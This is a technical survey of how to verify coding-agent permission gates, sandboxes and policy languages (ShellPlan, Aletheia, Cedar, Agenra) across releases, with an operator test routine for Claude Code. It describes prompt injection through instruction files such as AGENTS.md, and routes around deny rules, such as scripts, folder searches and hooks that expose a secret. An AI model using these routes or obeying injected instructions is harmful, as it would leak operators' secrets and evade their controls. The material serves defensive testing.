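In ShellPlan, an approval never changes the sandbox, so the fault in Codex can't occur there. The lists of permitted options matter as much as the single interpretation. An early version without the lists still allowed 32 of the 55 tool-option cases.

Li outlines proofs of two guarantees. The first is that if ShellPlan rejects a command, no part of it runs, and if ShellPlan approves one, every process it starts is a step of the approved plan or one of a few fixed read-only checks. The second is that a plan made up only of the 20 covered tools can write only to the output files it names and to a few harmless housekeeping files.

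This limit on file changes assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine's installed programs, its environment variables or the settings outside the project. It also assumes that the covered tools behave as ShellPlan's lists describe. Li checked this second assumption by comparing 1,213 options with the real tools, and found nine mismatches in an early round and none in the final one.

The limit also doesn't apply to test runners such as `npm test` and pytest, because they execute whatever code the project contains. In recordings of real agent sessions, ShellPlan approved 398 commands under a policy permitting pytest. Of these, 44 had effects beyond the read-only limit, all of them pytest runs, so ShellPlan can't replace a sandbox.

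To measure the cost, Li gave ten models 19 tasks each, 9 of them attacks and 10 harmless, under four types of protection:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | 2.1 ms |
| A second model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 ms |

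ShellPlan stopped every attack, but the models completed 19 fewer tasks with it in place. Most of the drop came from the four smaller models, which completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks, down from 33 without protection. The six most capable models completed 56 of 60. When ShellPlan held a command, the larger models could usually find another way to do the work.

The figure of 74 is somewhat unfair to ShellPlan, because four of the ten harmless tasks deliberately asked for shell features it doesn't support, and nobody was present to approve the commands it held. Results can still be worse in real sessions. ShellPlan accepted 343 of 564 read-only steps in the recordings, and none of the 108 from OpenHands, an agent that began every command by changing folder. ShellPlan can't yet follow the change, so OpenHands users would have to approve every command and would probably turn ShellPlan off.

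Li designed the defence, wrote most of the attacks and ran the comparison, so the zero success rates need independent confirmation. The study is a preprint, and Li won't release the code, full proofs and test results until the disclosure period ends. Even if the results are accurate, no successes in 90 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Li's own reviews found eight security faults in one version of ShellPlan, six in the next, and a rare case in the last that let a command write to Git data.

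Li wrote down predictions before running ShellPlan on the recorded sessions and on 1,523 commands from a public collection. In the recorded sessions, all 343 results Li compared with Bash's matched exactly. Li reported that one prediction failed because a command from the public collection gave different output in ShellPlan. Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex, where it stopped all five read-only attacks that had succeeded before. But the same experiment showed that Codex's startup code could run a program specified in the repository, outside the sandbox, before the model had proposed anything. No command gate can prevent that, so the startup code belongs in the operator's inventory of programs that act on project files.

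### Does the task need the permission at all?

ParseGap and ShellPlan take the policy as given, but a perfectly enforced policy can still permit too much. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs the access that a project asks for. It looks at instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell an agent how to build and test a project. An attacker can add a request to such a file, for instance to upload data before starting work.

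In one example, a developer wants a function renamed, but the instruction file also tells the agent to send an archive to an outside server. A language model translates the instruction to send the archive into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server. Aletheia first runs the task with all three permissions, then three more times, removing a different one each time. Every run starts from the original project and gives the agent the same instructions.

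Aletheia reports permission *p* as unnecessary if all three of these conditions hold:

- the result with every permission passes the project's functional tests;
- the result without *p* passes the same tests;
- removing *p* really reduced what the agent could reach.

The last condition is necessary because permissions overlap. If the agent has permission to read a whole folder, it can still read a file in that folder after losing its separate permission for that file. A failed run without *p* doesn't prove that the task needs *p*, since the agent may have failed for another reason.

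Aletheia flagged all 314 instruction files that contained an attack and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Shi and colleagues used only one model and one task, renaming a function. Almost any request for credentials or network access is unnecessary for that task, so the perfect detection rate is mainly evidence that the translation step found the requests. A legitimate instruction to publish a release would also look unnecessary, so an operator would have to test each file against the kinds of work it is meant to support.

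Aletheia is still useful for repeated checking, because an instruction file can change with any commit, and at these prices an operator could run it after each change. However, it depends on a working sandbox. If an update stopped the sandbox from blocking actions that require the missing permission, the agent could take them anyway and finish the task, and a necessary permission would look unnecessary. The operator should therefore run the sandbox's effect tests first.

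### One collection of commands, two releases

In June, all 16 of Adversa's rewritten commands got past OpenCode's filter, while in November OpenCode allowed about 10% of Li's generated commands. The version, the policy and the commands all differed, so these results don't show whether OpenCode had improved. Because Li tested only one version of each agent, it is also unclear whether any of the 17 causes is a regression.

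A regression test changes only the agent release. The tester gives both releases the same collection of commands, called a corpus, and keeps the project files, policy and container image the same. The tester needs to run the commands in Bash only once, because their effects don't depend on the agent. The Bash results stay valid until the shell, the tools or the project files change.

The tester compares the answers command by command:

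| Effect of the command | Older release | Newer release | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Deny or ask | Allow | Regression; hold the release |
| Forbidden | Deny | Ask | Weaker rule; hold the release unless the change was intended |
| Forbidden | Allow | Allow | Old fault, still open |
| Forbidden | Allow | Deny or ask | Repair; keep the command in the corpus |
| Harmless | Allow | Deny or ask | More interruptions; check before release |

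Comparing only the totals can miss changes between releases. If a new version of Codex blocked five of the 39 tool-option cases that it now allows and began to allow five others, the total would still be 39. Comparing releases also can't reveal a fault that exists in both, such as the one in Claude Code's network sandbox. Checking each answer against the recorded effects can reveal such a fault, even if the answer has never changed.

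*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a similar routine for developers, who record thousands of the gate's outputs in a table and rerun those cases after every change. Someone has to approve each altered entry and link it to the decision that caused it. Without that step, an engineer could just accept the new outputs, much as gptme's developers had written a test that treated the fault as correct behaviour. Other tests check every tool and fail if one has no declared permission behaviour, which catches new tools missing from the table. The project had no outside reviewers, so the paper describes a useful design but does not prove that it works.

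Existing test suites rarely compare releases in this way. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined an agent project with more than 300 automated tests and found that none measured how well the agent performed from one version to the next. Releases that passed every test still made the agent less effective or more expensive to run. The study, which concerns quality rather than permissions, suggests that such tests are missing because running a model on every code change is expensive. Decision tests avoid that cost. At 10 milliseconds per command, testing all 4,174 active commands would take about 42 seconds.

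Live trials are harder to compare, because results can change for reasons unrelated to the release. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran 1,929 recorded evaluations of coding agents and distinguished three such reasons: tests whose results vary between runs, competition for the processor, and changes in the test environment since the original run. A tester who sees a difference between releases should therefore run both several times on the same machine on the same day, instead of relying on the older release's saved result. A change from five forbidden effects in five trials to four in five could easily be due to chance.

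A corpus can also become less useful once a vendor knows its commands, because engineers may block those exact commands and leave the underlying fault in place. The tester can keep part of the corpus fixed for comparison and generate new variants of the same types for each release. When a new variant exposes a fault, the tester runs it on the previous release. If that release blocked it, the fault is a regression; otherwise, the fault was already there and the earlier corpus missed it. In both cases, the tester adds the variant to the fixed part.

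With saved installers, the tester can also find the release that introduced a regression by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding half the range. For the roughly 130 versions of Claude Code that Anthropic released between October 2025 and April 2026, this would take seven or eight runs if the rule broke only once.

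## Proving what a policy change does: Cedar and Agenra

Comparing two releases of a coding agent requires keeping the policy fixed, but operators also revise their policies. If a revision contains a mistake, a working approval gate will enforce it. Anyone who changes a policy therefore has to check both that the new text still forbids what it should and that the program enforces it as written.

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that developers use to define who may do what to which resource in an application. It has tools for both checks. Agenra, a research language from 2026, applies similar methods to the tools that AI agents call.

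### A tidier policy that permits more

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. An operator could write these three rules for an agent's edit tool:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"edit", resource in Folder::"src");
permit (principal, action == Action::"edit", resource)
  when { resource.inTask };
forbid (principal, action == Action::"edit", resource)
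  when { resource.protected };
```

The agent may edit source files and any file that the current task names, but never a protected file. Suppose a colleague tidies the policy by deleting the third rule and adding its condition to the first:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"edit", resource in Folder::"src")
  unless { resource.protected };
permit (principal, action == Action::"edit", resource)
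  when { resource.inTask };
```

The deleted rule limited both `permit` rules, while the new condition limits only one. The agent can now edit a protected file if the task names it:

| In `src` | Named in the task | Unprotected file, old → new | Protected file, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allow → allow | Deny → allow |
| Yes | No | Allow → allow | Deny → deny |
| No | Yes | Allow → allow | Deny → allow |
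| No | No | Deny → deny | Deny → deny |

A tester who tried only an ordinary file and a protected source file outside the task would see no change. Comparing the complete sets of permitted requests exposes the mistake. If the old policy permits the set *O* and the new one permits *N*, then *N* \ *O* contains the newly permitted requests and *O* \ *N* contains those no longer permitted. Here *N* \ *O* contains two of the eight combinations, and *O* \ *N* is empty.

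Real requests contain file names and other text, so nobody can list them all. Cedar's symbolic compiler instead translates both policies into logical formulas. An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist, then looks for a request that only one of the policies permits. If one exists, the developer gets it as an example.

The toolkit in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* classifies each policy revision as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each version permits something the other doesn't). In the worked example, the developer of a photo-sharing application moves a condition about private files out of a `permit` rule and into a separate `forbid` rule, which mistakenly blocks owners from their own private photos. The tool reports the new policy as less permissive.

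### When the rules stay the same and the actions change

A policy's meaning can also change without anyone editing the policy. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe two rules that each name one action, such as writing to a repository, and a single rule that lists both actions. The two versions are equivalent until someone adds a new action beneath "write" in the schema, the file that defines an application's actions and data types. Only the single rule then covers the new action.

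A new release of an agent could have the same effect by adding a tool to an existing group. The comparison therefore has to be repeated with each new schema, but this takes little time. Cutler and colleagues measured total times of about 45 to 134 milliseconds in three example applications.

Cedar's designers made complete comparison possible by leaving out features such as general loops, which limits what a policy can express. Rego, a popular and more expressive policy language, is based on Datalog, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. Even Cedar's nested folders caused difficulty, because a rule that no folder may contain itself would have to cover every possible folder, and the solver might never finish. The compiler therefore applies the rule only to the finite set of items that the policies refer to, and Cutler and colleagues proved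 by hand that this is enough.

The translation into formulas could contain mistakes. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports machine-checked proofs for five analyses in an AWS service, although users still have to trust the solver. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the code that simplifies the formulas. A demonstration tool built on the same work found possible authoring mistakes in 3 of 8 example applications.

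A comparison lists what changed, but a person still has to decide whether it should have changed. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system in which a language model writes Cedar policies, indicates how hard it is to state the intention correctly. When the researchers supplied a formal target, the system met it in all 221 benchmark tasks. When the system had to derive the target itself, its policy was equivalent to the reference policy in 89.0% of 200 cases. In the remaining cases, proving that the policy met its derived target would not have shown that it did what was intended.

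### How Amazon checks Cedar from release to release

The analysis assumes that Cedar's production code follows the language's definition. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how Amazon checks this. The engineers write each core component twice. One version is a readable model in Lean, a language whose tools can check mathematical proofs, and the other is fast production code in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines, and the production code has 15,693.

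The engineers prove that, for every input to the model, a matching `forbid` rule always results in a denial and the order of the rules never affects the decision. They also prove that evaluating a policy never causes a type error if the validator, which checks policies against the schema before use, has accepted it.

These proofs don't cover the Rust code. The engineers check that code against the model with differential testing, which runs both on millions of random policies and requests and compares the Rust code's answers to the model's. Some components, such as the parser, have no model, so the engineers test general properties instead. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should produce the same policy.

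| Technique | Faults found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Comparing the code with the model | 10 | The code accepted a form of IP address that the model rejected |
| Testing general properties of the code | 11 | The parser misread certain text patterns |

A disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong. In one case, the production code was right and the model had rejected a valid address.

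Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that random testing missed. In three cases the test generator didn't produce the rare input needed, in three it didn't produce malformed input, and in three the tests didn't call the faulty function. One of the nine was an error in how the production code decided whether an item belongs to a group, which any rule about a folder depends on. Another was that the validator could run forever, which only the proof work revealed.

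The number of tests can also be misleading. In a typical run, 35.5% of the generated conditions were simply "true" or "false", so they exercised very little code. A new generator reduced the share to 9.7%.

Amazon repeats the random tests daily on every supported version, for six hours per test target. With each version, the engineers save a small set of useful inputs and rerun them whenever the code changes. These inputs caught faults in new features before the daily tests ran. The Cedar project (2023) wrote in a design proposal that it uses proofs to gate releases, so a failed proof can hold back a release. The random testing has continued, and Pant (2026) reports in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that about 100 million tests now run each night.

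Amazon used a related method when it replaced an older Java authorisation engine. According to *Formally verified cloud scale authorization*, the engineers compared the new engine with the system's actual behaviour on about 10¹⁵ production samples. The comparison included shadow testing, in which a new program processes real requests but its answers have no effect. Real traffic contains combinations that a random generator may never produce, though it contains few deliberate attacks.

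Cedar can fail open even when it works exactly as defined, because it ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. In the three-rule example, a file record with no `protected` attribute would cause an error in the `forbid` rule, and either `permit` rule could then allow the edit. The same error in a `permit` rule only removes a permission. The validator prevents this problem if the data matches the schema, but validation is optional, so an operator should require it for every revision.

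### Agenra: permissions that an agent can use up

Cedar evaluates each request separately, but agents may need limits that depend on earlier calls, such as one email per task. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) studies permissions with quotas and shows that widening such a permission can break legitimate work.

Suppose permission 1 lets an agent delete B once, and permission 2 lets it delete A once. Agenra goes through the permissions in order and charges the first one that matches and has quota left. Someone then extends permission 1 to cover either A or B:

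| Deletions attempted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then B | Both allowed | B denied |
| A, then A again | Second denied | Both allowed |

The new policy still allows each deletion on its own, so comparing requests one at a time shows no loss of access. But if the agent deletes A first, it uses up permission 1 and can no longer delete B. The new policy also lets the agent delete A twice, which the old policy prevented.

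Let *T*(*P*) be the set of call sequences that policy *P* allows. Agenra treats two properties of a revision from *P* to *P*′ separately:

- it preserves workflows if *T*(*P*) ⊆ *T*(*P*′);
- it is safe if *T*(*P*′) contains no forbidden sequence.

Some revisions always preserve workflows, such as raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. For others, Agenra looks for a relation between the old and new usage counters. Whenever the old policy can charge a call, the new one must be able to charge it too, and the counters must still be related afterwards. If this holds from the starting state, the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, of any length. A Python program proposes the relation and Lean checks it, so a mistake in the proposal can't produce a false certificate. If Agenra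 finds no certificate, the revision may still preserve every workflow.

Safety needs a separate check. In the paper's main example, an agent may email Alice a public summary of a private report once. Raising the quota to two preserves every existing workflow but permits a second email. Agenra finds such violations by searching all sequences of modelled calls up to a chosen length. It also looks for at least one sequence that completes useful work, since a policy that denies everything would otherwise pass. The search took 0.8 seconds for sequences of six events and 154 seconds for eight, so it is practical only for short workflows.

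Shivakumar and colleagues tested the preservation check on 51 revisions. Agenra certified all 21 that a separate program had found to preserve every workflow, and none of the other 30. The researchers wrote the revisions themselves, so this result doesn't show how the check would perform on ordinary maintenance. They also tested a real change from Dyad, an open-source app builder that had raised a message quota from five to ten. Agenra certified the change, but its model left out Dyad's refunds for failed messages and its timed resets.

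In trials with fixed attacks, a Qwen model without protection sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra blocked every attempt, as did the researchers' simpler handwritten guard. But the original Agenra policy required the email's text to be public and didn't require it to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls recorded in the trials, that policy allowed five whose text came from another source, while the handwritten guard allowed none. Adding the missing rule blocked all five. Lean's proofs could not have revealed the omission, because they cover only the requirements in the policy.

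### Mutation testing: 67 altered policies

Mutation testing measures how well a set of checks detects mistakes. The tester makes many copies of a program or policy, called mutants, each with a small deliberate change, and runs the checks on every copy. If a mutant gets the same results as the original, either the change was harmless or the checks missed a mistake.

Shivakumar and colleagues analysed 67 mutants of their policies:

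| Outcome | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Permitted something forbidden | 5 |
| Lost useful work | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
| Same verdict as before | 31 |
| Rejected as invalid | 7 |

Of the mutants, 24 blocked useful work and seven permitted something forbidden, including five that did only the latter. If accidental edits follow a similar pattern, users would notice most of the harmful ones because useful work would be blocked, but they would miss those that only permit more. The paper doesn't describe the alterations, so the proportions may not apply to real mistakes.

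The 31 mutants with unchanged verdicts weren't necessarily harmless. The analysis checked only whether at least one forbidden sequence and at least one useful sequence existed, so a mutant that lost one of two useful sequences would get the same verdict as the original.

Operators can use mutation testing on their own decision tests by deleting one deny rule at a time from a copy of the settings and running all the tests. If every test still passes, none of them depends on that rule. With 30 deny rules and 300 test commands that take 10 milliseconds each, this takes 90 seconds.

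Deleting rules isn't enough to check the tests, because tests that catch a deletion can miss subtler changes. In the three-rule example, a test with a protected source file outside the task would detect the deletion of the `forbid` rule but would still pass after the colleague's revision. Other useful mutants move a condition, widen a path or change a denial to a prompt. Codex's built-in rule examples would miss a change from a denial to a prompt.

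### What carries over to coding agents

Cedar's analysis can cover every request because a request consists of an action, a resource and attributes of known types. Several coding agent actions also have this form, including reading a path, connecting to a host and calling a tool with structured arguments. An operator could translate the rules for these actions into Cedar and compare each revision with the previous one before developers receive it.

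Cedar has no equivalent of an ask rule, so the operator would need two comparisons, one of the actions that run without a prompt and one of all actions that the policy doesn't deny. If a revision turns a denial into a prompt, only the second comparison shows a difference.

The translation would have to treat rules as the agent does, including exceptions such as those written with an exclamation mark in Claude Code's deny lists. The operator can check this by sending random requests to both the translation and the real gate and comparing the results, as Amazon does with its model and production code. For file rules, the policy is useful only if the agent first resolves symbolic links correctly.

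Vendors could model the part of the gate that combines decisions from rules, hooks and settings, which is where Claude Code's hook faults arose. They could then prove that nothing in the model overrides a denial, and test the production gate against the model.

Shell commands are different because their effects depend on the shell, the utility and the state of the machine as well as the command's text, which is why Li's ParseGap runs each command. Cedar could prove that two sets of text patterns permit exactly the same command lines, but not that those commands are harmless.

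Agenra has the same limitation, because its guarantees assume that each tool has only the effects its developer declared. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a deletion tool with fewer effects than it had, the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. Nobody can list in advance everything a general shell tool might do, so an operator can instead assume that the tool may do anything the sandbox permits, and use policy comparison on the sandbox's lists of writable folders and reachable hosts. Effect tests then have to confirm that the installed sandbox enforces those lists.

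## A re-verification routine for operators, and what it needs from vendors

A proof about a policy is useful only if the installed agent enforces that policy, and an update can change whether it does. Operators therefore need a fixed set of scripted tests to run on each release before developers receive it.

Suppose a company uses Claude Code on macOS and Linux laptops, on Windows laptops through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL2), and in unattended builds. It has three rules: the agent may not read the `secrets` folder, run `git push`, or connect to any host. The company delivers them as managed settings:

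```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./secrets/**)", "Bash(git push *)",
             "WebFetch", "WebSearch"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": { "allowedDomains": [], "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true }
  }
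}
```

Closing the network takes several lines of configuration. According to *Claude Code COMPLETE* (Soldani, 2026), a practitioner's handbook for version 2.1.322, the sandbox's domain list limits shell commands but not the built-in web tools, so the company denies those tools separately. The agent program still contacts Anthropic, where the model runs.

`allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` stops developers from adding allow rules, but it also makes Claude Code ignore the deny rules in their own and each project's settings files. Before turning it on, the company should copy any project deny rules it relies on into the managed settings.

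### Four tests for each rule

Each rule needs a decision test, an effect test and two controls. The positive control checks that permitted work still succeeds, so a crashed agent can't pass. The negative control repeats the test with the rule removed, and the test must then fail. If it still passes, something other than the rule was producing the result.

| | `secrets` folder | `git push` | Closed network |
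|---|---|---|---|
| Decision test | The gate denies a read of the canary file | The gate denies the push and does not ask | The proxy refuses the test server's hostname |
| Effect test | The canary's random string never reaches the model | The test repository receives no commit | The test server logs no connection |
| Positive control | The agent reads a file in `docs` | `git commit` succeeds | An offline build succeeds, and the tester can reach the server from outside the sandbox |
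| Negative control | The string appears | The commit arrives | The server logs a connection once the list permits it |

For the push, the canary is an empty Git repository that serves as the project's remote on the same disposable machine. The tester has to put it in a folder where the sandbox permits writes. Otherwise the sandbox would block the push and the test would pass even if the deny rule had stopped working. The negative control reveals this mistake, because the commit doesn't arrive even after the tester removes the rule.

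Unattended runs can be similarly misleading. When nobody is present, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval, so a push can fail even without a deny rule. To avoid this, the tester adds an allow rule for the push to the test machine's managed settings. A working deny rule still blocks the push because denials take precedence, and the push goes ahead once the tester removes that rule.

Auto mode causes a third problem, because its classifier may block a forbidden action after the deny rule has failed, hiding the failure from the tester. According to Soldani, version 2.1.283 made auto mode the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Some plans had previously started in Manual, so a test that relied on the default there would have run in a different mode after the update. The test script should set the mode explicitly, and a second run should use whichever mode developers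 use.

Codex has a command that returns a permission decision without running the action. For Claude Code, Soldani advises having the agent attempt the denied action and then looking up the rule in `/permissions`, which suggests that no equivalent command exists. A script can instead read Claude Code's telemetry, where a `tool_decision` event records each permission decision and its source. Claude Code runs any action it allows, so these tests also need a disposable machine.

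### The canary exercise

An exercise in Soldani's handbook shows why one attempt to read the secrets file isn't enough. The reader puts an invented secret in a `.env` file, denies the agent access to it, and starts a session in Manual mode with the sandbox off. The agent tries to read the file with its built-in tool, with `cat`, and with a short script. The reader then turns on the sandbox and runs the script again.

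The table adds two routes that the handbook describes elsewhere:

| Attempt | Sandbox off | Sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in read tool | Gate refuses | Gate refuses |
| `cat .env` | Gate refuses | Gate refuses |
| Search of the whole folder that doesn't name the file | Secret exposed | Operating system refuses |
| Script that opens the file | Secret exposed | Operating system refuses |
| Hook or local tool server | Secret exposed | Secret exposed |

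With the sandbox off, the user sees a prompt that shows the script's name but doesn't mention the secret file. With the sandbox on, the script usually runs without a prompt and fails when it tries to open the file.

Soldani checked most claims about the product against Anthropic's documentation and confirmed only a few on a running copy. The table therefore gives the expected results, and an operator has to check whether the installed version produces them.

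Once the script prints the secret, the secret also appears in the session transcript, which Claude Code keeps as plain text for 30 days by default. A second script can easily automate the effect test by searching the transcript for the random string. If someone has turned transcripts off, the search will never find anything, but the negative control will reveal this. The secret must be fake, because a failed test also sends it to the model's provider.

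In the company's configuration, the gate and the sandbox both protect the file from `cat`. If an update broke the gate's rule, the sandbox would still block `cat` and hide the fault. So the tester should repeat the `cat` attempt with the sandbox off, even though developers never work that way.

### Conditions that can change the result

**Operating system.** Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so the company uses WSL2, where Claude Code reads the managed settings file from a Linux folder unless the company has configured it to inherit the Windows settings. Anthropic says that on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy prevents bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs until an administrator adds a profile. An operating-system upgrade can therefore stop the sandbox from starting even if Claude Code hasn't changed.

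In an interactive session, Claude Code asks before connecting to a tool server that a repository defines. In an unattended run it can't ask, and it connects anyway. Such a server runs outside the sandbox, so it could read the secrets folder or use the network. The tester can define a server that only writes a marker file, then check whether it starts in each type of session. Operators can prevent the connection by listing the server as disabled or by starting the run with `--strict-mcp-config`, which accepts only servers named on the command line.

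**Subagents.** Restrictions don't always reach every agent that a session starts. Before version 2.1.309, a tool denial given as a start-up option didn't reach teammates (a type of cooperating agent) running in separate terminal panes. A teammate in the same process can also show Manual in its status bar while running in the main agent's more permissive mode. Each rule therefore needs a test in which a subagent attempts the restricted action.

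A Cursor user reported in *Sandbox shell command runs with network permission without asking* that version 2.4.36 sometimes gave commands network access without asking, even though they had chosen to be asked every time. In the captured case, a second `brew install` ran without a prompt. The user had changed a setting during the same conversation, switching from approving every command to running commands automatically in the sandbox.

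Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that this "looks like a real bug" and suggested that the permission state might not update when settings change during a session. They recommended starting a new chat after any such change. The thread later closed automatically, with no fixed version named. The user couldn't reproduce the problem reliably and had seen it before, so the settings change is only a possible cause.

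Finding an intermittent fault takes repeated attempts. If a fault appears in 10% of attempts, a tester who makes 29 has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers should change settings during only half of the test sessions, to see whether the change matters. OpenAI's repairs to Codex showed that limits can disappear partway through a session. Claude Code reloads most settings during a session, so it needs this test too.

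With three operating systems and two options for each of the other conditions, there are 24 combinations. Six of them are enough to cover every pair of options:

| Operating system | Use | Agent | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | Interactive | Main | Unchanged |
| macOS | Unattended | Subagent | Changed |
| Linux | Interactive | Subagent | Unchanged |
| Linux | Unattended | Main | Changed |
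| WSL2 | Interactive | Main | Changed |
| WSL2 | Unattended | Subagent | Unchanged |

The twelve tests in the earlier table then require 72 runs per release instead of 288. This selection can miss a fault that occurs only under three conditions at once, such as one that affects only subagents in interactive sessions on macOS. The company can run all 24 combinations once a week.

### Scripted tool calls and live models

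Most of these tests can use prepared tool calls instead of a real model, so every release receives identical requests. Any difference in the results then comes from the agent program or its environment.

To do this with Claude Code, the tester runs a small server that returns the calls and sets the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the server's address. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code then doesn't fetch settings entered in Anthropic's admin console. If a company delivers its rules through the console, the scripted tests would run without them, so it has to put the same rules in a file on the test machine and check the normal delivery route in a separate session with a real model.

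Unlike scripted tests, live-model tests check whether the rules still cover the way the current model works. The tester gives the agent ordinary tasks that lead towards a forbidden action and keeps the results separate from the scripted results. Runs in which the model never attempts the action don't count, because a refusal can hide a broken rule.

If a rule fails in a proportion *p* of attempts, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible at 95% confidence:

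*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean attempts | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So a rule that passes 60 runs without a failure could still fail one time in 20. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Repeating the same scripted call 60 times doesn't meet this condition, because if the gate handles that call identically each time, the repeats amount to only one result. The company also can't pool 60 runs from each of ten releases unless it already knows that the failure rate stayed the same.

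The bound doesn't measure the risk from an attacker. If one command form in a million gets past a deny rule, the rule will almost certainly block 300 randomly chosen forms, but an attacker who knows the one form can use it every time. Protection against deliberate attacks has to come from tests based on known faults, systematic searches such as Li's for disagreements, and the sandbox.

### Making a missing sandbox a hard failure

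The company's policy sets `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit if it can't start the sandbox, and sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation still described `failIfUnavailable` this way in July 2026, and the November handbook also lists it.

To test the requirement, the company removes bubblewrap from a disposable Linux machine and starts Claude Code, which should exit. For the negative control, it removes the `failIfUnavailable` setting and starts Claude Code again. Claude Code should now keep running, which would show that the setting caused the exit.

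As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, no managed setting locked `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so developers could always add to it. A script run regularly can compare the list on each machine with the one the company approved.

Mistakes in the policy itself don't all have the same effect. Soldani lists how Claude Code handles them in recent versions:

| Mistake in the managed settings | What Claude Code does |
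|---|---|
| The file isn't valid JSON | Refuses to start |
| The developer's account has no permission to read the file, and no other managed source exists | Starts without the policy |
| `failIfUnavailable` has an invalid value | Ignores it, so the sandbox is no longer required |
| Another true-or-false sandbox setting is invalid | Uses the strictest value |
| The list of allowed tool servers is invalid | Allows no server that a user adds |
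| The entire list of denied tool servers is invalid | Blocks none of them |

The third row matters most because if the setting that makes Claude Code fail closed contains a mistake, that setting fails open. Anthropic chose this so that one bad policy update couldn't stop every developer from working. The reason is sensible, but it means operators can't assume that a setting is in effect just because they deployed it.

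These behaviours change too. According to the August copy of Anthropic's page, Claude Code ignored a settings file with invalid JSON and read the remaining sources as usual. Soldani reports that Claude Code has refused to start in this case since version 2.1.259.

A correct file can also have no effect. If several managed sources exist, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked one that contains any policy setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. If the company keeps its deny rules in a file and a colleague sets only the transcript retention period in the admin console, Claude Code ignores the deny rules because the console ranks higher. The `/status` command shows which source Claude Code selected and, since version 2.1.242, which it skipped. `claude doctor` lists invalid entries. The test script should save both outputs with the results.

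### Releasing a version in stages

The company first has to stop updates from reaching developers automatically. Anthropic offers a `stable` channel, which usually runs about a week behind and skips versions with major regressions. Setting `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` turns off automatic updates, and the company can then distribute versions itself. Managed settings can specify a minimum and maximum version, although Claude Code ignores either limit if its value is invalid.

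Each release then goes through five stages:

1. The company saves the installer and records the version, the settings and the operating-system image.
2. The scripted suite runs in all six set-ups, followed by the live-model tests.
3. If both pass, a few developers receive the version, with at least one on each operating system.
4. The company monitors those machines for two or three days.
5. Everyone receives the version, or the company restores the previous one.

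The script can test every release, but releases come out roughly once a day, so the company can't give each its own trial on developers' machines. Every few days, it can pick one release that passed and skip the others.

Claude Code's telemetry helps with the fourth stage. It records when someone changes the permission mode, connects a tool server or loads a plugin, and it counts approvals and refusals of code edits. By default, the metrics leave out the version number, so the company has to turn on `OTEL_METRICS_INCLUDE_VERSION` to compare releases. The company also has to set up its own alerts from these events.

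Elastic's detection rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* checks every five minutes for agents started with an option that turns off approval. It covers Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot and opencode. The rule examines only the options in the start command, so it won't detect a permissive mode set in a configuration file or a sandbox that failed to start. It also needs maintenance because agents' options change. For example, it looks for the Codex option `--full-auto`, which OpenAI has since removed. An operator can test the rule by starting each agent with an option that turns off approval on an isolated machine and checking that an alert arrives.

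If a canary shows that a rule has failed, the company should restore the previous version on every trial machine. An increase in prompts is less urgent and may have a harmless cause. If the company raised the minimum version in its policy for the new release, it will also need to lower it so that the old version can start.

An older version may interpret the same settings differently. Soldani's first edition contained an example policy with the wrong type of value for `strictKnownMarketplaces`, which restricts where plugins can come from. Versions before 2.1.277 ignored the line and restricted nothing, while later versions blocked every source. A company that had copied the example and then restored an older version would have lost the restriction. The tests therefore have to pass on both the new version and the one the company would restore.

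Updates and rollbacks don't affect sessions that are already running. Anthropic warns that a session left open for weeks can stay on an old version, because Claude Code checks the minimum version only when a session starts. After an urgent fix, the operator has to make developers restart their sessions.

### How long to hold a release

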